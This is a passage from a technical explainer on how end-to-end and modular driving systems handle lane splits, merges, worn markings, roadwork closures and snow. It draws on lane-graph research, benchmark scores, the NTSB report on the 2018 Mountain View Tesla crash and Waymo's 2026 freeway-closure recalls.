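The candidates may also divide up the recordings by something other than the branch, such as speed. Two drivers who take the same branch at 22 and 25 metres per second are 9 metres apart after three seconds, while two who take different branches at the same speed may be only 6 metres apart. The 2018 paper found a related problem at intersections, where matching by distance could pair a recorded path with a candidate for the wrong manoeuvre. Comparing the directions of the paths' end points worked better. On a motorway, however, two points 6 metres apart and 75 metres ahead differ in direction by less than five degrees.

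Planners now generate candidates with newer methods, such as diffusion and flow matching, and then score them, according to the overview in *MomWorld* (2026). *MeanFuser* (2026) shows one scene in which its planner offers both staying in the lane and changing to the left. In another, it draws candidates in groups of eight, and the planned speed rises from 3.45 metres per second in the slowest group to 9.11 in the fastest. Because candidates can differ in speed rather than branch, a long list doesn't guarantee one for each branch. Even if the list contains both, the probabilities reflect how often other people went each way and don't depend on where this passenger is going.

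### Giving the network the route

Codevilla and colleagues gave the network the missing information as a route command, such as "turn right at the next intersection". The command comes from the human driver's known intention during training, and from a navigation system or a passenger on the road. The network then averages only over drivers with the same command, who all took the same branch at a clearly labelled fork.

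Two ways of using the command were tested in a simulated town and on a one-fifth-scale truck. One network took the command as an extra input beside the camera image, but nothing in this design forces the network to use it. *Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation* (2019) reports that networks trained this way often ignore the command. Most driving is lane following, where the image alone is enough to predict the path.

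In the alternative design, the network has a shared part that processes the image and a separate output section for each command. The current command selects which section controls the car, and each section learns only from the recordings for its command. Codevilla and colleagues also put equal numbers of examples of each command into every training batch, so that straight driving did not dominate the training.

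The labels have to be accurate. If the command matches the recorded driver's choice 95 per cent of the time, the formula for squared error gives a prediction of 2.7 metres, which is close enough to the lane centre to be harmless. At 80 per cent, the prediction is back at 1.8 metres. Vague commands have the same effect. "Keep straight" identifies one path at a crossroads, but at a motorway fork both branches may bend slightly away from straight ahead. Where two exits are close together, "take the exit" could mean either.

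The navigation system must also locate the car correctly. Parallel roads just after a split may be only a few metres apart, which is within the error of an ordinary satellite fix. *Driving with Context* (2025) matches a car to a map using satellite positions, detected lane markings and the type of road scene. The lane markings were particularly useful for identifying which road the car had taken at a junction. So the route command, which is meant to resolve ambiguity in the camera images, may depend on detecting the lane markings correctly in those same images.

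### Switching between branches

A planner chooses a path again in every frame. If the probability of going left is 51 per cent in one frame and 49 per cent in the next, the chosen path jumps from the left branch to the right. The steering can't follow a target that alternates several times a second, so the car may end up heading between the branches even though each path was good.

*Don't Shake the Wheel* (2025) attributes such shifts and oscillations to planners that generate several candidate paths from the current frame alone. Its planner, MomAD, compares new candidates with its earlier path and favours those that continue it. The paper also introduced a measure of how much successive predictions differ. MomAD's successor, presented in *MomADv2* (2026), reduced the average difference on nuScenes by a further 6.6 per cent.

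Consistency is only useful if the path is right. A car that heads steadily for the gore area would score well on this measure. Keeping an earlier choice also delays correction when a clearer view shows that the choice was wrong, so a planner has to trade stability against speed of response. MomADv2 therefore uses its memory of earlier frames selectively.

### How to draw a line that divides

Modular systems, and end-to-end systems that also learn to map the road, face another difficulty because they need a data format in which a lane can fork.

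The simplest lane detectors have a fixed number of slots for lane lines, typically one for each edge of the car's own lane and one for the next line on either side. Suppose an exit opens on the right. The slot for the right-hand edge has been following a solid line, which now bends away along the ramp, while a new line begins at the gore area. The detector has to switch that slot from the old line to the new one. If it switches late, the detected lane widens as the ramp diverges, and a planner that centres the car between the two lines steers towards the exit.

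Other detectors describe each line or lane as a curve. A common choice is the cubic Bézier curve,

$$B(s) = (1-s)^3P_0 + 3(1-s)^2 s\,P_1 + 3(1-s)s^2P_2 + s^3P_3, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

which runs from $P_0$ to $P_3$, while $P_1$ and $P_2$ set its shape. This handles lines that start or end, but one curve can't divide. A fork needs either one curve for the approach and one for each branch, or two long curves that overlap on the approach. *B²F-Map* (2026), which combines lane lines estimated on many drives, notes that there is no unique way to represent a split or merge. Its software has to cut some lines into pieces and join them to others. If the training labels follow different conventions, the same fork again has several correct answers, and a network that averages them will put the dividing point where none of the labels has it.

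The third format is a sequence of points. Lane graphs usually use eleven points in three dimensions, or 33 numbers per lane. These can describe almost any shape, including shapes no real lane could have. *TopoCurve* (Deaconu and Diosan, 2026) observes that independently predicted points can produce jagged lanes that cross themselves. This makes the direction at a lane's end unreliable, and that direction matters for connecting the lane to the next one. The paper uses Bézier curves instead, with 12 numbers per lane. The curves fit the training lanes with a median error of about a centimetre, because the dataset already cuts complicated roads into simple pieces.

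A system that cuts lanes into pieces has to join them up again. At a split, the end of one piece and the starts of two others should be the same point, but a detector that predicts each piece separately may leave gaps. *TopoPoint* (2025) reduces these gaps by detecting the end points as objects in their own right. *SeqGrowGraph* (2025) shows other common errors, including duplicate centrelines and neighbouring lanes wrongly merged into one.

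### Predicting the lane graph

*TopoCurve* predicts a lane graph from the images of six or seven cameras. It converts the images into a view from above, refines 300 candidate lanes over six rounds, and then scores every ordered pair of candidates for whether the first leads into the second.

The correct answer is a table of zeros and ones. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a table with a row and a column for each lane, which records the transitions a car can make. If a 1 in row $i$, column $j$ means that lane $i$ leads into lane $j$, a split is a row with two ones and a merge is a column with two ones.

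*TopoCurve* computes the score for a connection from $i$ to $j$ as

$$g_{ij} = \sigma\big(e_i \cdot e_j + b_{ij}\big)$$

where $e_i$ and $e_j$ are lists of learned features for the two lanes and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A small network computes the correction $b_{ij}$ from the features, the distance between the end of lane $i$ and the start of lane $j$, and the angle between their directions at those points. Connected lanes in the training data point almost the same way, with an average cosine above 0.97. Direction is a strong clue at a city junction, where lanes cross at large angles. At a motorway exit, the ramp, the through lane and the lane beside it all point in nearly the same direction, so the network must rely more on position and appearance.

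A different approach generates the whole graph one lane at a time, much as a language model generates text. In *Generative Lane Topology Reasoning via Autoregressive Model with Geometry Prior*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) first trained a network, TopoGPT, on 3.3 million map scenes without camera images, then trained it to produce lane graphs from cameras. It can fill in lanes hidden behind traffic because it has learned how roads usually continue, and its lane ends line up well enough that a simple rule can connect any two within half a metre of each other. Fu and colleagues warn that these learned patterns may make it less reliable on uncommon layouts, and that an early mistake can spread to later lanes.

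### What the benchmarks measure

Most of this work uses OpenLane-V2, a benchmark with 1,000 scenes each from Argoverse 2 and nuScenes. Its connection score, $\mathrm{TOP}_{ll}$, ranks the connections predicted for each real lane by confidence and averages the precision at each correct one. Suppose a lane leads into a ramp and a through lane, and the network ranks the ramp first, a wrong lane second and the through lane third. The precision is 1 at the ramp and 2/3 at the through lane, so the lane scores 0.83. If the network misses the ramp and ranks the through lane first, the lane scores 0.5.

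The overall score combines this with three others:

$$\mathrm{OLS} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\mathrm{DET}_l + \mathrm{DET}_t + \sqrt{\mathrm{TOP}_{ll}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{TOP}_{lt}}\right)$$

$\mathrm{DET}_l$ and $\mathrm{DET}_t$ measure how well the network detects lanes and traffic lights and signs, respectively, and $\mathrm{TOP}_{lt}$ measures how well it matches lights and signs to lanes. All four scores lie between 0 and 1 in the formula, but papers multiply them by 100. The square roots increase the contribution of the connection scores, so a score of 30.7 counts as 55.4.

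*TopoCurve* scores 50.6 overall on the Argoverse 2 scenes and 51.2 on the nuScenes scenes, the best reported overall scores for end-to-end networks that use only cameras. Its connection scores are 30.7 and 30.8.

A low connection score could mean the network connects lanes badly or fails to find them. To separate these causes, Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Refine Connections, Close the Gap*, calculated the score each network would get if it made no mistakes connecting the lanes it had detected correctly. They also trained a second network to repair the connections, using real lane graphs that they had corrupted with shifted and false lanes.

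| Network and test scenes | Connection score | After repair | With perfect connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopoNet, Argoverse 2 | 10.9 | 21.8 | 24.4 |
| TopoMLP, Argoverse 2 | 21.6 | 24.4 | 25.0 |
| TopoPoint (retrained), Argoverse 2 | 28.1 | 28.2 | 29.7 |
| SMART, Argoverse 2 | 37.0 | 40.1 | 40.9 |
| TopoNet (retrained), Argoverse 2, separate places | 3.3 | 10.2 | 11.5 |

TopoNet, an older network, loses more than half of its possible score to poor connections. For SMART, which also uses satellite images and navigation maps, perfect connections would add less than four points, and the repair network recovers most of those. The remaining loss comes from lanes that the network misses or puts in the wrong place. Moving to new places also degrades detection the most. With no geographic overlap between training and test scenes, even perfect connections would give TopoNet a score of only 11.5.

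An ordinary navigation map helps a network detect lanes and work out how they connect. In *Coherent Online Road Topology Estimation and Reasoning with Standard-Definition Maps* (2025), adding one raised the lane detection score from 32.1 to 35.8 and the connection score from 28.6 to 31.3.

These averages mix splits and merges with lanes that simply continue. TopoGPT's results include a separate measure, split detection accuracy. TopoGPT scores 26.9 on the Argoverse 2 scenes and 25.8 on the nuScenes scenes, while TopoPoint scores 19.6 and 13.2. None of these papers reports a matching figure for merges. Both datasets come from cities, so the split scores reflect urban junctions more than motorway exits.

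A car can sometimes follow its route even when the network scores low. Wang and colleagues checked whether the predicted connections preserved the full path that the recording car drove, typically 70 to 110 metres. TopoMLP, TopoLogic and SMART preserved between 91 and 95 per cent of these paths before repair, and TopoNet preserved 39 per cent. The test included only routes on which the network had found every necessary lane, so it gives little evidence about places where a lane is missing. Better connections also improved forecasts of the car's own movement. With TopoNet's lanes, the share of cases in which the best of six forecasts missed by more than 2 metres after three seconds fell from 8.4 to 6.1 per cent.

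### Connections that come and go

Predicted lane graphs also change from frame to frame. Wang and colleagues followed pairs of lanes that stayed in view for at least five frames, recorded half a second apart. The predicted connection between the lanes changed from one frame to the next 10 to 24 per cent of the time, depending on the network. Repair lowered SMART's rate from 10.5 to 6.4 per cent but left TopoNet's at 24 per cent.

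Uchida, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report in *WASABI* that, in a driving system at Sony Honda Mobility, losing the car's own lane caused abrupt stops, wrong connections between lanes disrupted route following, and errors in lane position made the steering oscillate. Their software tracks lanes from frame to frame and accepts a connection if it scores high enough in at least five of the last ten frames. It also removes duplicate lanes and adds connections between lane ends that are close together and point the same way.

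On 16 recorded sequences, this raised the F1 score for connections, which accounts for both missed and false ones, from 0.834 to 0.948. It also reduced changes in connections between frames by 63 per cent. Most of this reduction did not depend on the vote. When the team switched off all tracking over time, the rate of changes rose only from 0.00134 to 0.00142, compared with 0.00365 for the original network, because the geometric clean-up prevented many of the same changes. Voting over five frames takes half a second at ten frames a second, and a car at 110 km/h travels about 15 metres in that time. The sequences were internal company data, so other groups cannot compare their methods on them.

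### A map of lines that nobody painted

A map can supply the layout of a fork without recording its markings. Shon and colleagues at Nissan built D2HDMap around drivelines, the unpainted lines down the middle of each lane. At a split, one driveline becomes two, so the network has the layout before the cameras have a clear view of the gore area. Drivelines are also easier to create and update than a full HD map.

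The software selects the drivelines around the car's estimated position and draws them as an image. It combines this image with a map of the network's earlier predictions, and uses both as a starting point for detecting lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings in the camera images. On nuScenes, with separate training and test regions, removing the drivelines at test time lowered the score for lane dividers from 48.6 to 35.4 and for road edges from 63.3 to 55.1. The score for crossings was about 22 or 23 either way, because the path of traffic gives little information about where people cross.

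The map helps only if it is in the right place, and a slightly misplaced one can be worse than none. A heading error of 2.5 degrees shifts the map sideways by 1.3 metres at a point 30 metres ahead, which is over a third of a lane. Even after D2HDMap was trained with typical errors of half a metre and 2.5 degrees, such errors lowered its overall score from 44.8 to 35.1, below the 37.8 it reached with no drivelines. Without that training, the score fell to 33.3.

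Shon and colleagues took the drivelines from the datasets' own maps, so they did not test roads that had changed since they were mapped. They also did not score forks separately. The gain on lane dividers makes it plausible that drivelines help at forks, but does not show that they do.

### Merges

A merge poses different problems from a split. Both lanes lead to the same place, so the car doesn't have to choose between destinations. It has to find where its lane ends and fit in with the traffic in the other lane.

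A disappearing lane usually narrows gradually. If a 3.6-metre lane tapers to nothing over 180 metres, it loses 2 centimetres of width per metre, or 40 centimetres in the first 20 metres. At a distance of 100 metres, a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels shows that loss as a change of four pixels. A detector with fixed slots may keep reporting a lane until its two edges meet. A lane graph can represent the merge properly, but the network must still predict where the two lanes join, and drivers move over at many points along the taper.

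The dashed line between the lanes often stops before the narrowing lane does. Two lanes of 3.6 metres then look like a single lane 7.2 metres wide. A planner that centres the car between the visible lines would steer it 1.8 metres sideways, so that it straddles the missing line. *Learning Lane-Structured Conditioning Fields for Online HD Mapping* (2026) describes a version of the OpenLane-V2 labels that marks each lane boundary as solid, dashed or non-visible, so a network can learn to output a boundary where there is no paint. In tests by Uchida and colleagues, the predicted boundary type was right for only 74 to 78 per cent of correctly detected lanes, and for 76 to 80 per cent after their software processed the output.

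At merges, other vehicles create a new version of the averaging problem. Suppose a car on a ramp could enter 15 metres ahead of a lorry or 15 metres behind it, and half the recorded drivers did each. A model trained with squared error learns the average of the two positions, which puts the car alongside the lorry. A route command doesn't help, because both choices follow the same route. Having the model output several candidate paths helps, but the planner then has to predict whether the lorry driver will make room.

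A driving system can't predict a merge well by forecasting each driver separately. If each of two drivers goes first half the time, separate forecasts imply a 25 per cent chance that both go and a 25 per cent chance that both wait, but almost every merge ends with one driver ahead. A joint forecast can give each of those two outcomes a probability of one half and rule out the rest. *Multiple Futures Prediction* (2019) introduced an early network of this kind. The network learned to distinguish turning, going straight and stopping in simulated traffic without labels, and it forecast the movements of real vehicles more accurately than earlier methods. The paper did not report separately on who yields at merges.

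The other driver also reacts to what the car does. In recordings, people often merge after someone has started to make room, so merging is associated with being let in. A network can learn that association without learning that the gap came first, and then predict that a driver will yield because the car is merging. Replaying recorded traffic can't reveal this mistake, because the recorded vehicles follow the same tracks whatever the car does. Testing for it requires a closed-loop simulation in which the other drivers respond to the car, including some who refuse to give way.

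## Worn markings, closed lanes and outdated maps

A driving system can fail at a fork or merge even when the paint, signs and map all show the same lanes. On many roads they don't match, because tyres have worn the paint away, crews have put cones across a lane that the map shows as open, or a resurfaced road may still have faint traces of its old lines. The system then has to work out which source is right.

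The standard way to combine two measurements of the same thing is to weight each by its reliability. Suppose the map places the lane centre at $m$ with a typical error of $\sigma_m$, and the cameras place it at $c$ with a typical error of $\sigma_c$. If the errors are random and independent, the best estimate is

$$\hat{x} = \frac{m/\sigma_m^2 + c/\sigma_c^2}{1/\sigma_m^2 + 1/\sigma_c^2}$$

If the map's typical error is 10 centimetres and the cameras' is 30, the map gets nine-tenths of the weight. That is sensible as long as the road has not changed. If a crew repaints the lane 2 metres to the right, the formula moves the estimate by only 20 centimetres, and the car aims 1.8 metres to the left of the new lane's centre.

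Software can tell that something is wrong, because a 2-metre gap is about six times what errors of this size normally produce. But it can't tell from the gap which source to drop, because an outdated map and a good camera reading produce the same gap as an accurate map and a camera network that is following an old line.

A network that receives both a map and camera images learns from its training data how much to rely on each. If the map was right in nearly every recorded scene, the network has few examples from which to learn when to rely on the images instead. Shon and colleagues trained a mapping network with a full HD map, and it learned to depend on the map in this way. Systems that steer by painted lines can depend just as heavily on the paint.

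### The Mountain View crash

On the morning of 23 March 2018, a software engineer was driving to work through Mountain View, California, in a Tesla Model X with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, kept the car in its lane by following the markings and the vehicle ahead. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) uses data stored in the car to reconstruct the crash that followed.

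He was in the second lane from the left on US-101. The lane to his left was about to split off to another highway, and a gore area 192 metres long separated the two lanes. It widened to 5.3 metres at its far end, where a crash cushion stood in front of a concrete barrier. A white line 20 centimetres wide ran along each side. The line that formed the left edge of his lane was worn and faded for the first half of the gore area. The other line was easier to see, and there were no stripes between the two lines.

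| Seconds before impact | Distance to the crash cushion | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 | 171 m | 103 km/h | Autopilot turns the steering wheel 5.6 degrees to the left |
| 3.9 | 114 m | 100 km/h | The car is inside the gore area, no longer detects a car ahead and begins to accelerate |
| 1.9 | 58 m | 105 km/h | The car is still accelerating |
| 0 | 0 m | 114 km/h (71 mph) | The car hits the crash cushion |

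The steering error caused the car to accelerate. The driver had set a cruising speed of 75 mph (121 km/h), and the car had been going slower only because it was following a sedan about 25 metres ahead. The sedan stayed in its lane, so once the Tesla was in the gore area, the cruise control detected no vehicle ahead and sped up. The collision warning and emergency braking did not activate. Tesla had designed them to detect vehicles, and NHTSA's tests of such systems used only vehicle-shaped targets, at up to 45 mph.

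The NTSB never established exactly why Autopilot steered left. Tesla's engineers suspected that it had briefly lost track of the lane lines, had picked up a stronger line on the left side of the gore area, or both. The sun was shining towards the camera from slightly to the left. Investigators who drove the route a few days later found only minor glare and could see the lines, but they could not determine how the light had affected the camera.

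The car's position four seconds before the impact also suggests that the software was treating the gore area's two lines as a lane. The car was roughly centred between them. If the gore area widened evenly, it was about 2.2 metres across at that point, barely wider than the car. If the software had only mistaken the far line for the left edge of the car's own lane, centring would have moved the car about 1.1 metres and left it straddling the worn line. This is an inference from the geometry. The NTSB concluded only that limitations of the vision software kept the car from staying in the correct lane.

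Autopilot had probably made the same mistake before. The driver had told family and a friend that the car steered towards the barrier there, and he texted the friend about it four days before the crash. Investigators examined 15 days of records from his morning drives and found two similar swerves, on 27 February and 19 March, which appeared to be near the same spot. Both times his hands were on the wheel, and he steered back within two seconds. So the scene caused the error on some mornings but not others, and nobody has identified why.

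On the day of the crash, he did not correct it in the six seconds between the swerve and the impact. A game was open on his phone, and the phone's data use was consistent with playing it. The car had detected no hands on the wheel for about a third of the time that Autopilot was on. It had given three warnings early in the trip but none in the last 15 minutes. Under those conditions, the software allowed up to three minutes without hands before it gave a first warning.

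The NTSB gave two probable causes for the crash. Autopilot steered the car into the gore area because of system limitations, and the driver did not respond because he was distracted, likely by the game, and relied too much on Autopilot. Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver's engagement contributed by making it easier for him to stop paying attention.

The Tesla driver's injuries were worse because a Toyota had crushed the crash cushion 11 days earlier and nobody had replaced it. The NTSB attributed this to the California Highway Patrol's failure to report the damage and to systemic repair problems at the state transportation department. The Toyota's driver had survived hitting the cushion at more than 75 mph, and the NTSB concluded that the Tesla's driver most likely would have survived too if the cushion had been working.

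Human drivers also had trouble at this spot, as the Toyota crash shows. Vehicles had hit the same cushion at least five times in three years, once fatally, and it had needed more than twice as many repairs as any other at a left exit in the district. An unusual layout with poor markings can mislead both human drivers and networks, but the Tesla's driver knew about this hazard, and Autopilot did not retain his corrections.

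### What has changed since 2018

Tesla had released a software update nine days before the crash, partly to improve the recognition of faded markings. The company tried 13 times to send it to the car, but the wireless connection was too poor. The NTSB could not say whether the update would have prevented the crash.

In June 2018, Tesla added an immediate warning for when the driver's hands are off the wheel and the software detects either an unusual lane line, or no valid lane and no car ahead. The same update introduced braking for some unidentified obstacles, with up to 2.5 seconds of warning. Tesla has since replaced most of the system. The network that now steers its cars does not have to choose lane lines and then centre the car between them, so the crash is poor evidence of how often current software makes this mistake.

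In 2018, Tesla instructed drivers not to use automatic steering where lane markings were "absent, faded, or ambiguous". But drivers could switch it on wherever it detected markings, so this limit on the operational design domain was only advice. To follow it, the man in Mountain View would have had to notice at motorway speed that one line had faded, much the same task the software failed at.

The same weakness appeared at other interchanges. A Tesla on Autopilot had hit a lane divider in Hayward, California, in September 2017, without injuring its driver. When engineers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, drove a Model S on public roads, Autopilot sometimes lost track of the markings and drifted or tried to leave the road. According to IIHS's *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation* (2018), lane markings and pavement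 seams seemed to cause it problems where highways split. The engineers had seen similar problems in other makers' systems. They didn't count failures per split, so the drives don't show how common the problem was.

Seams are a plausible cause because worn paint looks much like them. Suppose fresh paint reflects 50 per cent of the light and asphalt 10 per cent. When three-quarters of the paint has gone, a patch of the line reflects 20 per cent on average, and its contrast with the road has fallen from 40 percentage points to 10. A strip of sealant or a polished tyre track can differ from the asphalt by as much. At 100 metres, the line is also only about two pixels wide in the earlier example camera, so there is little texture to distinguish paint from anything else.

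Very small marks can mislead a driving system. In 2019, researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab put three stickers on the road at an intersection, and a Tesla on Autopilot detected them as a lane line and steered towards the oncoming lane. The researchers chose the positions deliberately, so the test is weak evidence of how ordinary dirt or wear affects the system. Tests by Uchida and colleagues showed that newer networks still detect lane boundaries incorrectly.

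Road agencies can make lanes easier for cameras to detect. The 2023 edition of the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, the US standard for signs and markings, added a part on automated vehicles. For machine vision, it recommends lines at least 6 inches (15 centimetres) wide on freeways and ramps, dotted lines that carry the edge line across the mouth of a ramp, and chevrons in the gore areas at exits. The dotted lines address the edge-line shortcut described earlier. The manual also recommends continuous markings where work zones begin and where lanes shift.

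Agencies do not have to follow these recommendations, and new designs do not help once the paint wears off. The lines in Mountain View were already wider than 6 inches when the crash happened. A marking also helps a network only if the network has been trained to interpret it. The state added chevrons at the site four months after the crash. Tesla told the NTSB that the chevrons would not have changed what the car's software did that day but might help later versions.

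### Closed lanes and Waymo's recalls

At roadworks, a lane can be closed even when its markings are fresh and the map shows every lane in the right place. The only evidence of the closure may be a sign and a row of cones. Cones along a closed freeway lane can stand 40 metres apart, leaving gaps that a car can easily drive through, and at 100 metres a 70-centimetre cone is seven pixels tall in the example camera. A system has to treat the separate cones as a continuous barrier and give that barrier priority over the lines on the road and the lanes in the map.

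Waymo's driverless taxis have lidar and radar as well as cameras, but they have still driven into closed freeway lanes at least 24 times in 2026. The first 13 cases led Waymo to recall all 3,871 of its vehicles that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. The recall is a formal notice that Waymo will fix a safety defect, mostly by changing software, and the cars can stay in service. Waymo describes the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

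| Dates in 2026 | Reported entries | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures |
| 18 May | 7 in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, sent out new software from 16 June and began to resume freeway service on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Narrowed the conditions for freeway driving on 6 November |
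| 9 November | 3 | Stopped freeway service nationwide after California banned it |

In Phoenix, the cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered work zones that the road authority had planned in advance. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones that marked off a lane. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a passenger in one of the May incidents said that the lanes "were kind of all merging" on the approach and that the car sped up despite signs, lights and police ahead.

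The later entries led to a second recall, 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) takes the October and November dates from the recall documents. On 6 November, Waymo changed its operating conditions to keep cars away from freeway closures, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026), but the last three entries came three days later. Waymo was still working on a remedy when it filed the recall on 19 November, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports. In the meantime, it kept the cars off freeways.

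California had already done so. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the agency pointed to the three cars that entered a closure on US-101 near Burlingame and another that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. According to Rivers, the Interstate 280 incident happened a day after the three entries, and the car briefly drove onto the shoulder. Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the closed lanes and that it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

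The entries resumed about three months after every car had received the June software. The changes may have worked for closures like those of April and May but not for other arrangements of cones, signs and lanes, which would be expected if the system had learned particular layouts more than the general idea of a closed lane. Another possible explanation is that the fleet was driving more freeway miles and so meeting more closures, a few of which would go wrong even if the software handled most of them. The June filing omits the number of closures the cars passed correctly, so it gives no failure rate to compare with later months or with human drivers.

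Federal investigators had known of similar incidents for two years. In May 2024, NHTSA asked Waymo about cars that had driven into construction zones, among other problems. The agency noted that several of the incidents it listed involved collisions with "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". The software may have failed to detect these objects, or it may have detected them and chosen a bad path anyway.

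### Seeing a closure and acting on it

In its June filing, Waymo attributed the defect to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo said the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the ramp closure signs. For the seven Bay Area entries, it gave the same two possible causes without saying which applied. At least some of those cars may have detected the cones and driven between them to avoid something that the software ranked as worse.

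A simple model shows how either fault leads to the same behaviour. Suppose the planner believes with probability $p$ that a lane is closed, and treats entering a closed lane as having a cost $C_z$. Staying out has its own risk, such as braking hard in front of fast traffic, with probability $q$ and cost $C_h$. A planner that minimises expected cost enters the lane if

$$p\,C_z < q\,C_h$$

Let $q$ be 0.1 and $C_h$ be 100, so the right-hand side is 10. A planner that sets the penalty for a closed lane at 30 but puts the probability of closure at only 30 per cent gets 9 on the left and drives in. A planner that puts the probability at 90 per cent but sets the penalty at 10 also gets 9 and drives in. The two cars look identical from the outside, but better cameras or brighter cones would help the first planner and do almost nothing for the second.

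Waymo has not published its planner's rules, but the June remedy addressed both faults. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards and slow down when the car might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to let its remote staff do more to help a car that has entered one. Advance information is useful because it doesn't depend on the sensors. A stored map goes out of date when a crew closes a lane, but Waymo can update it to alert thousands of cars quickly if it learns of the closure in time.

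The flooding recall is a clearer case of a car that detected a hazard and responded badly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road in San Antonio, slowed down, drove on and was swept away, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and its interim remedy used weather restrictions and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that might flood.

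These cases suggest that some failures in unusual scenes are not failures to see. The failures may still depend on training data. If engineers or a training program adjusted the planner's priorities on ordinary freeway driving, the data would have included constant sudden braking and close traffic but very few closed lanes. A poorly chosen penalty for entering a closed lane would then have had little effect on the results. Waymo has not said whether its planner's priorities were learned or set by hand, so this is only a possibility.

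### A low crash rate with a repeated error

By its own analysis, Waymo has a good overall safety record, which does not conflict with the recalls. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026. In June, the company put the reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths at 92 per cent, according to Engadget.

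The crash rate counts injuries, so it leaves out a car that speeds past a road crew without hitting anyone. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions from the October and November entries, which also came after the period that the 82 per cent figure covers.

Even if such entries did cause injuries, they might hardly change the average. To compare Waymo's overall rate with that of human drivers on the same roads, one can multiply Waymo's relative risk in each kind of scene by that scene's share of human injury crashes, and add up the results. In an invented example, closed lanes account for 0.1 per cent of human injury crashes, and Waymo's cars are ten times as dangerous there as people are. Everywhere else they have 83 per cent fewer injury crashes. The total is

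$$0.001 \times 10 + 0.999 \times 0.17 \approx 0.18$$

which is still 82 per cent fewer than human drivers. Solving the problem with closed lanes completely would improve the headline figure by a single percentage point. This is the rare-scene effect from earlier in a different form.

The absence of injuries so far is also limited evidence of safety. If none of the 24 reported entries hurt anyone and each carried the same independent risk, the chance of injury per entry could still be as high as about 12 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, because $0.88^{24}$ is roughly 0.05. But the entries weren't independent. Five happened on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November, so they amount to fewer than 24 separate trials, and the true limit is higher.

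That clustering sets a driverless fleet apart from human traffic. If a confusing row of cones misleads one human driver, the next may well notice the mistake and stay out. Waymo's cars run the same software, so a closure that misleads one is likely to mislead the next, until somebody blocks the route or the layout changes. Even if a fleet has far fewer crashes than human drivers, several of its cars can still enter the same work zone in one night.

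Passengers and other drivers benefit from the low average crash rate, but the danger in a closed lane is mostly to the crew working there. Infobae reports that transport unions and road workers' associations have raised this objection, noting that a worker can normally make eye contact with a driver. California's condition for lifting the ban reflects the same concern. Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and a low crash rate over all roads would not be enough.

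## Snow on the road: driving without visible lanes

A few centimetres of snow can hide every line on the road for kilometres, along with the kerbs and the edge of the asphalt, whereas worn paint and badly placed cones leave some marks to follow. Ploughs also leave ridges in the snow and passing cars leave dark wheel tracks, and both run along the road much as painted lines do.

In *Addressing Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles on Winter Roads*, Rajamani reports measurements from a University of Minnesota test car showing that snow stays on lane lines longer than inside the lane, where tyres help to melt it. A road can therefore look half clear while its markings are still covered.

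### False lines and missing space

A car's left and right wheels are about 1.6 metres apart, so traffic in one lane leaves two dark strips with a band of snow between them. The band is pale like paint, but it lies in the middle of the lane. Software that mistook it for the left edge of a 3.6-metre lane would place the lane's centre 1.8 metres too far to the right, on the real right-hand line. The band is several times wider than a painted line, so a network trained on enough snowy roads can learn the difference. It is less likely to learn this from recordings of dry roads, where most long pale strips are paint.

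Snowbanks narrow the road. Suppose a street has two lanes, each 3.6 metres wide, and a plough has left a snowbank one metre wide along each kerb. If a car 1.9 metres wide follows the middle of its mapped lane, its right side is 85 centimetres from the kerb, which is 15 centimetres inside the snowbank. The car has to move towards the centre of the road, and so does oncoming traffic. When two cars of this width pass with equal gaps, they have about 47 centimetres between them and the same between each car and the snowbank beside it.

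### Following the map or following the traffic

Human drivers on a snow-covered road steer by the tracks of the vehicles ahead. They form what Rajamani calls "pseudo-lanes", which may differ from the painted lanes in position and number. For example, if one side of a three-lane motorway is 10.8 metres wide and loses a metre to snow at each edge, traffic may settle into two streams, each centred 2.2 metres from the middle. A car that follows the mapped middle lane then drives between the two streams, with 30 centimetres to spare on either side. This can happen even if the map is accurate and the car's position estimate is perfect, because the other drivers are not following the mapped lanes.

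Following steady traffic in the same direction is usually safer. Fresh tracks are good evidence that the snow there is passable and that no kerb or traffic island lies underneath. Nearby drivers also expect everyone to follow the same tracks.

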